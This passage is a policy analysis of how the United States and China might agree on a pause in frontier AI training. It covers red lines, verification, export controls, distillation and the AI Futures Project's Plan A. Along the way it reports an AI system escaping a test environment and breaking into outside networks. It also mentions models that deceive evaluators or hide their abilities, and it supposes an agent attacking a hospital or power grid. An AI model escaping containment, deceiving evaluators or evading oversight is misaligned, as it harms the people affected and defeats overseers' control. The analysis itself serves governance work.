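It would be more practical to respond before a model reaches the red line. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company now tracks some abilities before they reach a critical level, and begins assessing and reducing the risk at that earlier stage. An agreement could similarly require closer monitoring when a model succeeds at part of an attack and a halt when it completes the whole attack. The earlier line would leave room for error, although it would not help if a model hid its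 abilities completely.

Companies already set such limits for themselves, but they define critical abilities differently. The campaign's organisers want governments to make these definitions consistent. Without a common definition, an American and a Chinese company could test equally dangerous models and reach opposite conclusions about whether to stop.

### What developers do

The best-known proposal to restrict what developers do would bar them from letting AI systems build more capable successors without human control. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) gives two reasons to treat this as a separate danger. AI agents with the wrong goals, or rogue employees, could cause harm from inside a company. Capabilities could also improve too quickly for governments to notice new threats, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, in time to respond.

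A size limit would miss much of this work because many experiments use little computing power. A capability limit might apply only after the more capable successor had been built. A rule about the work itself could take effect earlier, but someone inside the company would have to notice the violation.

A company could satisfy a requirement for "explicit human approval" by having one employee approve 10,000 experiments with a single click. The rule would therefore have to specify what the employee must review, how many experiments one approval may cover, and who may start the final training run.

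The draft treaty avoids some of these problems by restricting research whether a person or an AI does it. It covers major improvements in training general-purpose models, training methods designed to avoid monitoring, and advances in AI chips and their manufacture. An international division would decide which projects to ban and which to let continue under supervision. Governments would have to stop anyone from funding, teaching or publishing banned research. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance AI's general abilities.

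American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, place auditors in high-risk organisations, and monitor where former AI researchers work. The drafters estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers. Inspectors could also check the code used in monitored training runs, where developers could use only methods on an approved list. A new method would give inspectors reason to suspect banned research.

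Developers could present general research as work on an application, or keep a discovery secret until the pause ended. Researchers would also lose the freedom to publish ordinary scientific results, which makes this limit the most intrusive of the four.

The drafters admit it is much harder to check what existing models are working on than whether someone is training a new one. They considered this manageable because, in August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to substantially speed up the creation of superintelligence. METR's later finding that AI help had nearly doubled the rate of improvement at Anthropic weakens that argument. A pause that begins now would depend more on rules about AI research than the drafters assumed.

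### What states do with AI

The two governments have already agreed to one limit on their own use of AI. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites this as evidence that rivals can agree on limits.

The statement is a useful precedent, but it does not restrict training. A government could comply with it while training ever larger models, including models that advise its generals. Neither side can realistically inspect the other's nuclear command system, so each relies mainly on the other wanting to keep control of its own weapons. A government has less reason to limit training, since it may expect to benefit from a more capable model.

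Even this line leaves room for interpretation. If an AI system reports an incoming attack and recommends a response, an officer may have only a few minutes to accept or reject its advice. The officer would formally make the decision, but might have no independent information to base it on. A stricter rule could require a separate warning source that does not use AI.

Other proposed limits on use would ban weapons that kill without meaningful human control and AI for mass surveillance. In 2021, all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation against mass surveillance and social scoring. The recommendation has no inspectors, so its adoption is weak evidence that governments would accept a rule that others could check.

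### Risks that China now recognises

China's official guidance has moved closer to the concerns of the Beijing scientists. The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, from a national technical committee on cybersecurity, identifies three risks that matter for a pause: AI that repeatedly improves itself, models that deceive evaluators, and models that escape test environments. The technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that the framework also recommends that developers validate safety during training.

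Self-improvement and deception are on the scientists' list. An AI escaped from a test environment at OpenAI in July 2026, so governments have a real incident to use when they define the red line on escape. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has separately named uncontrollable agents as a subject for the new talks with China.

The framework is non-binding guidance, and Zhao says it gives independent evaluators no enforceable right to follow a model's training. It shows that Chinese officials take these risks seriously enough to write them down. To set a red line, the two governments would also have to agree on how to measure each risk and what to do when a model crosses the limit.

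### A model crosses a line in testing

To see how *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* might work, suppose an American company wants to train a new model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP on 1,000 H100s. The run takes about six days at the speed the drafters assume. The US government reports the run in advance to the treaty's technical body and gives the body's staff access to the code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector at the data centre both approve the run in writing.

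On the third day, the company tests a saved copy of the unfinished model. The model breaks into a simulated hospital network without help and shuts down its computers, which suggests it has crossed the scientists' red line on cyberattacks.

The draft requires governments to report the training run, but it does not explicitly require the company to report an alarming test result immediately. If the company stays silent, the technical body has to discover the problem through its own tests or from a whistleblower. An agreement should set a deadline, perhaps 12 hours, for the company to inform both its regulator and the technical body.

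**Who confirms it?** The technical body asks for the saved copy and repeats the test at its own facility or in a monitored data centre. Chinese officials do not get access to the model. It is less clear how much they learn about the test, because one article allows for a summary while another requires the body to share all its information with both governments. A full record of the attack could help someone repeat it, so the agreement should specify in advance what the body will share.

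The technical body can order a pause in a training run, or in all runs of the same type, until it considers them safe to continue. Its director can also immediately lower the FLOP thresholds for 30 days if delay would create a security risk.

The weak point is the veto that the United States and China each hold over the body's decisions. Washington could cancel a pause on an American company. If Beijing complained, Washington would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, but the training run would need only three more days to finish. Beijing could request a special inspection, but Washington would have to consent to it. Negotiators could fix this by making pause orders binding until an independent panel reviews them, or by denying a government a veto in cases that involve its own companies.

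A pause in training would also leave the saved copy intact. The company could still run it, and if its weights leaked, so could anyone with enough chips. The order would also need to stop inference on that model and place its weights in secure storage controlled by both governments. The company could keep serving customers with its older models unless the technical body found that they could carry out the same attack.

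## Where do Washington and Beijing stand on a pause?

Neither government has proposed a halt to AI training. President Trump opposes slowing American companies down. Chinese officials call for joint work on AI risks, but Chinese state media have described the most prominent American plan for a slowdown as a way to contain China. At two summits in the autumn of 2026, the two countries agreed to discuss the risks and to warn each other about serious incidents, but they announced no limit on training and no inspections.

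### Trump's objections

Two days after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, Trump called efforts to slow AI development part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could allow China to overtake the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). On 29 September his administration reached an accord with AI companies, but it is voluntary and so gives the government no power to stop a training run.

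China could overtake the United States this way only if it kept training while American companies slowed down, so Trump's objection does not apply to a pause that both countries observe. But he has also rejected international rules in general. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen in November, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Superintelligence, or SI, is his administration's name for all AI. That position would be hard to reconcile with an international body that could stop an American training run.

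Trump sounded more flexible after the summit. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports him as saying that he and President Xi Jinping both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but none that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Trump also announced "joint guardrails" with China. A training pause that lets inference continue would protect AI companies' current sales. It might still destroy that much value, because investors have probably paid for models that the companies have yet to train.

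Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI talks, gave a different reason for continuing. He told CNBC that Chinese models were behind "any SI-based attack that you see", and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. The first claim is wrong, since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. The second is harder to dismiss, because during a pause attackers could keep using existing models while defenders would have to do without better ones.

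Some members of Congress disagree with the administration. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wrote in a November post that Congress should "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban artificial superintelligence, without waiting until 2027. She was responding to an essay in which Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that humanity could lose control of the technology. Her post shows that a halt has support in Congress, but it is not a bill and is little evidence of how many of her colleagues would vote for one. Senator Mark Kelly's two bills from June, neither of which Congress has passed, aim more narrowly to preserve human judgement in the armed forces' use of AI.

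### How Beijing answered Amodei

On 14 September, the Chinese Foreign Ministry responded to Amodei's essay. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and that all parties should work together. In the remarks news agencies reported, he neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown.

Global Times, a state-run newspaper, was much harsher, calling the essay "packed with containment provisions targeting China" and, in essence, a "Cold War playbook" for AI. The newspaper is often more combative than Chinese diplomats, so its editorial is weaker evidence of government policy than Guo's statement.

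Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article the day before Guo spoke. He accused "certain nations", meaning the United States, of using their advantages in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere. He also warned that hostile forces could use AI to threaten China's political system, ideology and critical information infrastructure. He wanted China to speed up work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks, according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026).

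Chen's concerns only partly match those of Western advocates of a pause. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and he was writing about foreign enemies and political stability as well as accidents. Beijing might consider a model that spread criticism of the Communist Party a security risk, while Washington might consider the criticism ordinary speech. Both governments would worry about attacks on infrastructure.

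Other Chinese statements come closer to supporting a pause. Chinese scientists helped write the 2024 red lines on self-improvement and deception, and the official Framework 3.0 now lists both as risks. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Beijing has also proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack and were trained on sensitive data, which suggests that it would restrict its own companies for security reasons. These controls would limit who gets the tools but would not stop anyone from training them.

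China prefers to discuss AI rules among many countries. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally based in Shanghai, to coordinate AI governance and help developing countries share in the technology. Xi has since called for a governance framework among the countries of the Global South. The organization could give more governments a say in a pause, but China presented it as a means of cooperation and access. It would need much stronger powers to halt training.

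### Why a slowdown looks like containment

In his essay, Amodei asked AI companies to slow down and Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, notes that Amodei also asked for a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of foreign data centres. Amodei wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", but he also described a Chinese lead in AI as a grave danger. A Chinese official could therefore reasonably conclude that the plan was meant to keep China second.

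In November the United States adopted new export controls against smuggling and against renting high-end chips in third countries. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites Institute for Progress estimates that China had been on course to get nearly a third of its advanced computing from rented overseas data centres by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggled chips. How much of that computing China loses will depend on enforcement.

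China's Commerce Ministry said the rules violated understandings between the two presidents. On 4 December Guo warned against a "technological iron curtain". Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026) reports that the new rules have already slowed the development of some Chinese models. From Beijing's point of view, Washington has already imposed a slowdown on China alone.

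Even an equal halt on training would leave China at a disadvantage if inference continued. ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to only about a seventh of the world's AI computing power, so American companies could probably run far more inference, and on better models. A halt would at least stop the American lead in training from growing, which might appeal to Beijing if it expected to fall further behind.

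Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said on 1 December that the United States was "not pursuing the strangulation of China" (The Korea Times, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026). In the same discussion, he insisted on a favourable balance of power in the Indo-Pacific. Bessent's statement that the United States "must stay ahead" in AI gives Beijing further reason to doubt that Washington would accept equality.

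The two governments therefore fear different kinds of pause. Trump says he fears a slowdown that China ignores, while Chinese critics fear one that preserves the American lead. Better verification would help with the first concern but not the second.

### The September summit

Trump and Xi first agreed in Beijing in May to hold new AI safety talks, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first session, held in the United States in September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the session was part of the two countries' regular trade consultations.

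That arrangement gives the talks senior leadership and a regular schedule. It also makes them depend on trade relations, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Trade officials could agree on a hotline, but they would need engineers and intelligence officers to negotiate data-centre inspections.

At the Washington summit, the presidents agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents and to continue the dialogue. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* compares the two governments' statements and finds them similar apart from the name of the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", but the Chinese Foreign Ministry continued to write "AI". The difference might matter in a treaty, because "superintelligence" usually means systems far beyond human ability, but under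 the administration's usage a ban on it would cover nearly every chatbot.

Their later accounts differ more in substance:

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose of the talks | Guard against shared risks, prevent misunderstandings and compare ways to test models before release | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
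| Incident channel | A direct line for alerts about serious incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
| Military AI, discussed in November | No major military action by AI without human involvement | AI should remain under human control |

### What the incident channel could do

Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American training run and breaks into the network of a Chinese power company. Washington could use the channel to tell Beijing that the intrusion was an accident and to share technical details to help the company shut the agent out. This could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. But Beijing would have to trust Washington's claim that nobody had ordered the attack, and the published terms would not require the American company to stop the training run.

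The governments have left the basic procedure unclear. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public explanation of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Stephen Wu, an investment-fund founder, asked whether the text defines an incident, and whether a stolen model or a market crash caused by AI would count as one.

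The Chinese side seems to want more precise rules. Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, describes three subjects for the November talks in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, citing a person involved in the Chinese negotiations. The first is a common way to classify risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control. The second is rules on which incidents a government must report, how quickly, and what follows if it does not. The third is a framework that gives more countries a voice.

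The second subject comes closest to a binding obligation. If the governments agreed on a deadline for reporting an escaped model, they would have a small rule, and each could sometimes detect when the other broke it. They would also start a shared record of what goes wrong, which they would need if they later wanted to decide when training should stop.

Bessent's agenda focused on testing. In a speech on 10 November, covered in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the countries to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release. Two weeks later, in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article for the Chinese business outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri proposed that the countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Such rules would restrict a model's release, not its training.

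### November: a statement about military AI

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". This goes further than the 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only nuclear weapons.

The agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA. Volny's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account mentions human control of AI in general but no specific limits on military systems. The Czech news site also asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. The agreement does not define a major action or include a way to check compliance, so it is useful mainly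 as a sign that both leaders are willing to discuss the subject.

The separate AI dialogue was also due by the end of November. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news outlet udn, reported that both sides had confirmed it for the 27th, again within the trade consultations. By early December, neither government appeared to have published an outcome, and it was unclear whether the meeting had taken place. If it did, officials may have made progress in private, but there is no public evidence that they settled how the incident channel will work.

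### What they have not agreed

The published agendas of the two governments do not include a pause. They have not announced a limit on the size of training runs, a list of forbidden AI abilities or a restriction on AI research done by AI. Neither government has publicly promised to declare its chips to the other or admit the other's inspectors.

Some of the obstacles have little to do with AI. The American and Chinese militaries have been trying to finish a memorandum on preventing accidents, a much more familiar subject than AI, but The Korea Times reports that disagreements among American officials have slowed it. An agreement to let Chinese inspectors into American AI companies would face far stronger resistance.

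Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thinks Trump can approve talks more easily because he is confident in the American lead. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Defining a serious incident and setting a reporting deadline would be realistic goals for the next round of talks, since both governments already say they want the channel to work.

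## What would a deal between the United States and China have to settle?

American AI models are roughly half a year ahead of Chinese ones, and a deal would have to settle whether a pause preserves that lead or lets China close it. If both countries stopped training on the same day, Chinese critics would see the frozen lead as containment. If China could keep training until it caught up, the United States would give up an advantage that its export controls are meant to protect. Anthropic, for example, argues that democracies must lead in AI and that the United States should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party "to catch up".

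Each government will accept a deal only if it prefers the deal to what it expects without one. Beijing might accept a deal that froze the American lead if it expected to fall further behind. Washington might let China draw level if it expected to lose its lead anyway, or if it feared an accident more than it feared a rival. At present both have reasons to be optimistic about winning, so they have little reason to stop. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire told a panel that the United States has an advantage but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

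### What Plan A would give each side

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* is the most detailed proposal for such a deal. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction, and puts the chance of something like it happening at 5–20%. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote it, discussed its terms in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

Under Plan A, the two governments would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, and chip companies would sell only to licensed customers. The governments would also track down existing chips and move nearly all of them to monitored data centres, or "whitesites", which the other side's auditors could inspect. Astral Codex Ten reports that the monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready. Kokotajlo's team expects the initial equipment to cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring to add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new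 data centre.

In the early 2030s, companies in both countries would resume training more capable models under a shared ceiling, which the two governments would raise at the same time and by the same amount. The companies would stop again in the mid-2030s, when AI had reached about the level of the best human experts, and spend roughly ten years using those models to make more powerful AI safe.

AI companies would also have to publish how they train their models and what happens in their research clusters, though their customers' conversations would stay private. Kokotajlo expects this openness to let other companies and countries catch up. He wants that because he thinks it would be dangerous for a few companies or one government to control the most powerful AI.

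The terms suit China because it is behind. It would get American research methods and enforced parity with the United States. The United States would get good evidence that China was not secretly advancing, and time to work on safety.

### Would either side want it?

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman makes the main case against Plan A. He argues that monitoring can show whether a government has broken its promises but cannot give it a reason to keep them as technology and leaders change. The concessions that would attract Beijing are the ones most likely to make the deal unacceptable in Washington. Beijing, in turn, would probably reject a deal that kept a decisive American advantage.

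He also doubts that understanding the danger would make Chinese leaders want such a deal. Even with a full understanding, they might prefer weaker AI under their own control to an arrangement that exposes research, restricts the armed forces and reduces the Party's power. Plan A would also require each country to be good at what the other does well. China can direct companies and build infrastructure quickly, but is poorly suited to independent audits. The United States has stronger courts and outside experts, but its data centres are private property and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent.

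*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, questions whether China would feel threatened enough to agree. China leads in batteries, power plants, industrial robots and many other technologies, so its leaders may not believe that a lag of about eight months in AI would be fatal. One of Plan A's authors replied that if China caught up, it would have less reason for a deal but the United States would have more, because the side falling behind usually has more to gain from one.

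That reply explains why one side might want a deal, but both must want it at the same time. In the scenario, a series of alarming advances persuades Washington, while Beijing fears both losing control of AI and losing the race. A serious accident could persuade both governments. But the escape at OpenAI in July led only to talks and an incident channel, so a deal would probably take something worse.

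### Equal or unequal limits

The two governments could freeze their companies' models at their current capabilities or set one ceiling for both countries. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines results from many tests, while DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 145. A freeze then would have held both companies at those scores. A common ceiling of 152 would have stopped OpenAI but let DeepSeek gain seven points. Negotiators could also have agreed on a ceiling of 149 for Chinese models and given Beijing something else in return.

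Epoch AI's index is too imprecise for bargaining over such small differences. Its range for GPT-5.2, 149 to 157, is wider than the gap between the two models. A limit in FLOP would be easier to measure, but a low one would amount to a freeze. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would apply equally to everyone, but it would prevent China from training a model to match the best American ones.

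A deal could instead restrict the supply of new chips and let research continue. In the discussion of Plan A, one supporter estimated that this might delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years, and one of the scenario's authors called it competitive with the published plan. But it would also preserve the American advantage in computing, so Beijing would probably demand a larger share of the chips that factories still made.

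Washington could reduce China's disadvantage in inference by selling China chips for monitored, inference-only data centres. China would gain computing power it could use during the pause, and American inspectors would know where the chips were.

### Do export controls help or hurt?

The Institute for Progress wants Washington to tighten its export controls before it negotiates. It estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing as China and a lead of about eight months. Tighter controls could increase the computing advantage to more than 100 times. If the United States also blocked distillation, its lead could grow to more than two years in the best case. The institute expects a larger lead to give Washington more time to manage risks and more leverage in negotiations. By this logic, China will agree to stop only if it thinks it is losing, and Washington should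 not give up its advantage before China agrees.

*Why America Wins*, an earlier analysis by the AI Futures Project, tentatively estimated that the controls made computing about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. The Institute for Progress lists four gaps in the controls: approved sales of chips such as the H200, smuggling, foreign factories that may supply Chinese front companies, and cloud rentals. The November rules target smuggling and rentals.

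The objection is that a deal also needs trust, which is scarcer than leverage. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a collection of essays from Tsinghua University, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn that treating China only as a rival leaves less room to cooperate on shared risks. Washington also adopted the controls to protect its lead, not to obtain a pause, so Beijing has little reason to believe that agreeing to a pause would end them.

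Export controls give Washington leverage only if it is willing to relax them in return for something. A larger American lead may also make American leaders less interested in a deal, even as it makes Chinese leaders more interested. Friedman suggests conditional relief from the controls as one of several smaller steps, which seems more promising than keeping all the controls or lifting them first. For example, Washington could license 50,000 chips for a Chinese data centre after American inspectors had installed their equipment there, and another 50,000 after six months without a violation. Because China could expel the inspectors in a day and Washington could not take the chips back, small deliveries would limit the loss if the deal failed.

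### Distillation, theft and access to existing models

If a pause allowed inference to continue, American companies would still sell access to the models that Chinese companies want to copy. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that, according to Anthropic, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million interactions that Anthropic judged to be distillation attempts. ChinaTalk reports a later campaign by Alibaba involving 151 million exchanges.

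The American companies consider distillation a breach of their terms of service, which is a matter of contract. CNAS (2026) treats it as a security threat, partly because distilled models could soon help Chinese developers speed up their own AI research. The two governments would have to agree on which view applies. If distillation counted as a treaty violation, Washington could hold Beijing responsible for the conduct of private Chinese companies.

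Technical barriers make distillation harder but don't prevent it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that measures such as hiding its models' full reasoning have cut the data that distillers can collect by 90–99%. But ChinaTalk notes that a customer who uses a model for programming still sees the code it writes and many of the actions it takes. Chinese developers can test that code and train on the code that works. Resellers also provide access to American models through foreign proxies.

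During a pause, the limit on training would do more to stop distillation than any rule about accounts. Answers stolen from an American model are of little use to a company that cannot train a large model on them, although it could use them in a small run or save them until the pause ended. Washington might therefore be able to offer Chinese businesses legal access to American models as part of the deal.

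Theft of a model's weights is more serious, because the thief can run the model without training anything. The Institute for Progress says AI companies cannot currently stop well-resourced states from stealing weights. A promise not to steal would be hard to verify, so both governments would have to improve their companies' security whatever the agreement said. Plan A would reduce the incentive to steal by requiring companies to publish their research.

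In the discussion of Plan A, one critic argued that publishing discoveries would speed up AI research everywhere. The critic suggested restricting publication and letting American and Chinese officials watch each other's laboratories instead. Another participant replied that both governments would then learn of any much more efficient method and could use it secretly. If publication would help a third country or a criminal group, and secrecy would help the two governments cheat, negotiators might do best to prohibit some research altogether, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes.

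### Military computing

The presidents' statements on human control of weapons leave open whether military data centres would be subject to a pause. Exempting them would allow either government to move a training run to a military site, but including them would require each to let its rival into some of its most secret buildings.

Sun Chenghao, one of the Tsinghua researchers, thinks mutual transparency about nuclear weapons and other key strategic systems would be difficult to achieve soon and that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. He suggests persuading Britain, France and Russia to accept human control over the use of nuclear weapons, then discussing whether to extend the principle to other strategic systems. These steps could build trust, but they would not limit the training of military AI.

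One compromise would be to allow each side a small amount of unmonitored computing. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At that speed, 1,000 H100s would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, less than Grok-3's training used, and chips run slower than that in real training. The allowance would permit some secret inference, but far too little for a military that wanted to use frontier models widely. Outsiders would also struggle to confirm that a closed base held 1,000 chips and not 10,000.

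### Other countries

A deal between the United States and China would need cooperation from other countries. The Institute for Progress calls Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 the best current Chinese model, and the White House has asserted that Moonshot trained it on Nvidia chips in Thailand. A pause that ignored chips rented abroad would let companies from both countries train models this way. The deal would also need the Netherlands to cooperate on lithography machines, Taiwan on advanced processors and South Korea on memory.

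Kokotajlo's team would start with a deal between the United States and China and eventually extend it to every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. Astral Codex Ten describes these countries as having little real say. In return for following the rules, they would get data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth it creates.

Friedman thinks this greatly underestimates them. They could bargain for exemptions, access to technology, security guarantees or a share of the profits. Taiwan is the hardest case, because Beijing claims the island as its territory. Taipei might fear that Washington would trade away Taiwan's security for an AI deal, and Beijing would probably refuse to let Taiwan sign as a state. Taiwan's factories could still accept inspectors under a separate arrangement with Washington.

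Host countries also have leverage. Thailand would lose business if it expelled Chinese customers, so an agreement would have to offer it a reason to comply, such as priority for inference-only data centres. The Institute for Progress suggests that countries with national AI institutes, which test and study AI for their governments, begin by working on common risk guidelines and verification methods. They would then help design the rules before Washington and Beijing asked them to enforce those rules.

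### Who settles a dispute?

In one episode of Plan A, a Chinese company finds a way for a model to keep learning while in use. Chinese regulators consider the method acceptable, but American regulators want to ban it. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who threaten each other until Xi agrees to a ban that also applies to American companies. A deal that pauses training but allows inference would also have to settle whether to permit this kind of learning, because it changes the model's weights while the model is serving customers.

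*Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A leaves the two governments to argue over disputes with no procedure for settling them, even though each would be able to destroy much of the other's computing. The World Trade Organization, by contrast, has a dispute system meant to keep raw power from dictating the result. The essay also doubts that the two governments could agree on such a system, because neither would want to give a third country the deciding vote.

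The author who replied said the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better procedure. The author thought openness and case-by-case bargaining would still improve on the present. Kokotajlo compares the deal to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when officials who distrusted each other coordinated constantly. But the two governments were fighting the same enemy, which made it much easier to keep cooperating after a quarrel.

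For a pause, the parties could avoid some votes by agreeing that a new method stays forbidden until both governments approve it. Either government could then block useful work, but neither would have to accept a method it considered dangerous. A default like this can't settle accusations of cheating, because someone has to decide what happened. A panel with one member from each side and a neutral chair could rule on the facts within a fixed time and leave the response to the governments. Both governments would have to give up the veto over findings that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty lets them keep.

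### Could the United States pause first?

A pause by the United States alone would avoid most of these negotiations. AI Futures Project favours a global agreement, but Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. How long the United States could wait for China's answer depends on how quickly China would catch up.

| Source | How far behind China is | If it had to manage without American advances |
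|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 7 months on average, with a range of 4 to 14 | No estimate |
| ChinaTalk | 6–7 months | 13–14 months behind |
| AI Futures Project | 4–8 months | About a year to catch up after an American halt |

ChinaTalk begins with Epoch AI's average, which compares the release dates of American and Chinese models. It then uses an Institute for Progress estimate based on computing power. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much AI computing as the leading Chinese ones, which past trends suggest should put them about 13 months ahead. The institute estimates that distillation wins back 6.5 of those months, partly on the basis of experiments by DeepSeek. The two calculations are:

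13 − 6.5 = 6.5 months behind with distillation

7 + 6.5 = 13.5 months behind without it

The first result is encouragingly close to the gap that Epoch AI measured, but the evidence on distillation is thin. The headline figures also leave out the months that American companies hold back their best models before release. ChinaTalk estimates that this delay makes the real American lead about two months longer.

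China also gains in other ways from following the United States. Its companies can buy training data and practice tasks more cheaply a few months after American companies have used them. They can also copy ideas. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release. In *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) disputes the importance of distillation, arguing that it helps Chinese companies but is far from the main driver of their progress. If he is right, China would slow down less after an American pause and catch up sooner.

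AI Futures Project's one-year figure is a judgement, given without a calculation. It puts the raw lead at four to eight months and adds time because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. Its figure also measures something different from ChinaTalk's. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's. The two are equal only if the follower improves as fast as the leader did.

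The one-year figure may be too long for a pause that spares inference. Chinese companies could keep distilling the best American models while American companies sold them, and would lose that help only when they tried to surpass those models. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably slow down without losing its lead, but it considers limits on computing or AI-assisted research and longer delays before release, not a complete halt.

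A pause by the United States alone could therefore last perhaps six months to a year before American leaders came under heavy pressure to end it. AI Futures Project thinks this would still be worthwhile because China might follow, regulators would gain experience, and American companies could use the time to protect their models from theft. An agreement between the two countries could last for years, possibly decades, but would take much longer to prepare.

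Washington could combine the two approaches by announcing a six-month halt and offering to extend it if Beijing stopped by a certain date. China would have closed part of the gap by then, so it would have less reason to call the freeze containment. American leaders would have to give up some of their lead to provide that reassurance, and decide in advance how much they were willing to lose.

### From incident notices to limits

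Friedman recommends narrow obligations at first, with limited inspections and concessions that either side can reverse. Combined with the Institute for Progress's proposals for the current dialogue, this suggests the following order:

| Step | What each side would do | What it would need first |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notices | Report serious escapes and accidental attacks by a deadline | A law requiring its own companies to report them |
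| Common tests | Compare how it measures dangerous abilities | Rules on what testers may share |
| Verification trial | Open one civilian data centre to the other's equipment | Working prototypes |
| Chip declarations | List its large data centres and allow spot checks | Agreement on military sites and rented chips |
| First limit | Accept a ceiling above its largest planned training run | Monitoring at all large declared sites |
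| Halt | Lower the ceiling and convert data centres to inference | Tested equipment and a way to settle disputes |

Incident notices require little, but they depend on what companies tell their governments. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would need domestic reporting systems before they could agree on when to alert each other. He suggested that an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country could trigger a notice. Kyle Chan expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

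Common testing has a modest precedent in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that both American and Chinese companies signed in Seoul in 2024. The governments could also agree early to keep powerful models away from terrorists and criminals. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that Bessent described this as the aim of the talks in May. Neither government would have to concede anything to the other, although Chinese companies that publish their models' weights would face new restrictions.

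The verification trial matters most because it would replace arguments about equipment with evidence. Each country could choose a data centre with no military customers, run agreed workloads there, and let the other side's engineers try to detect hidden training. The Institute for Progress, which proposes building a fully verifiable data centre in the United States, acknowledges that American government involvement could make other countries trust the technology less. Chinese engineers should therefore be able to examine the designs from the start.

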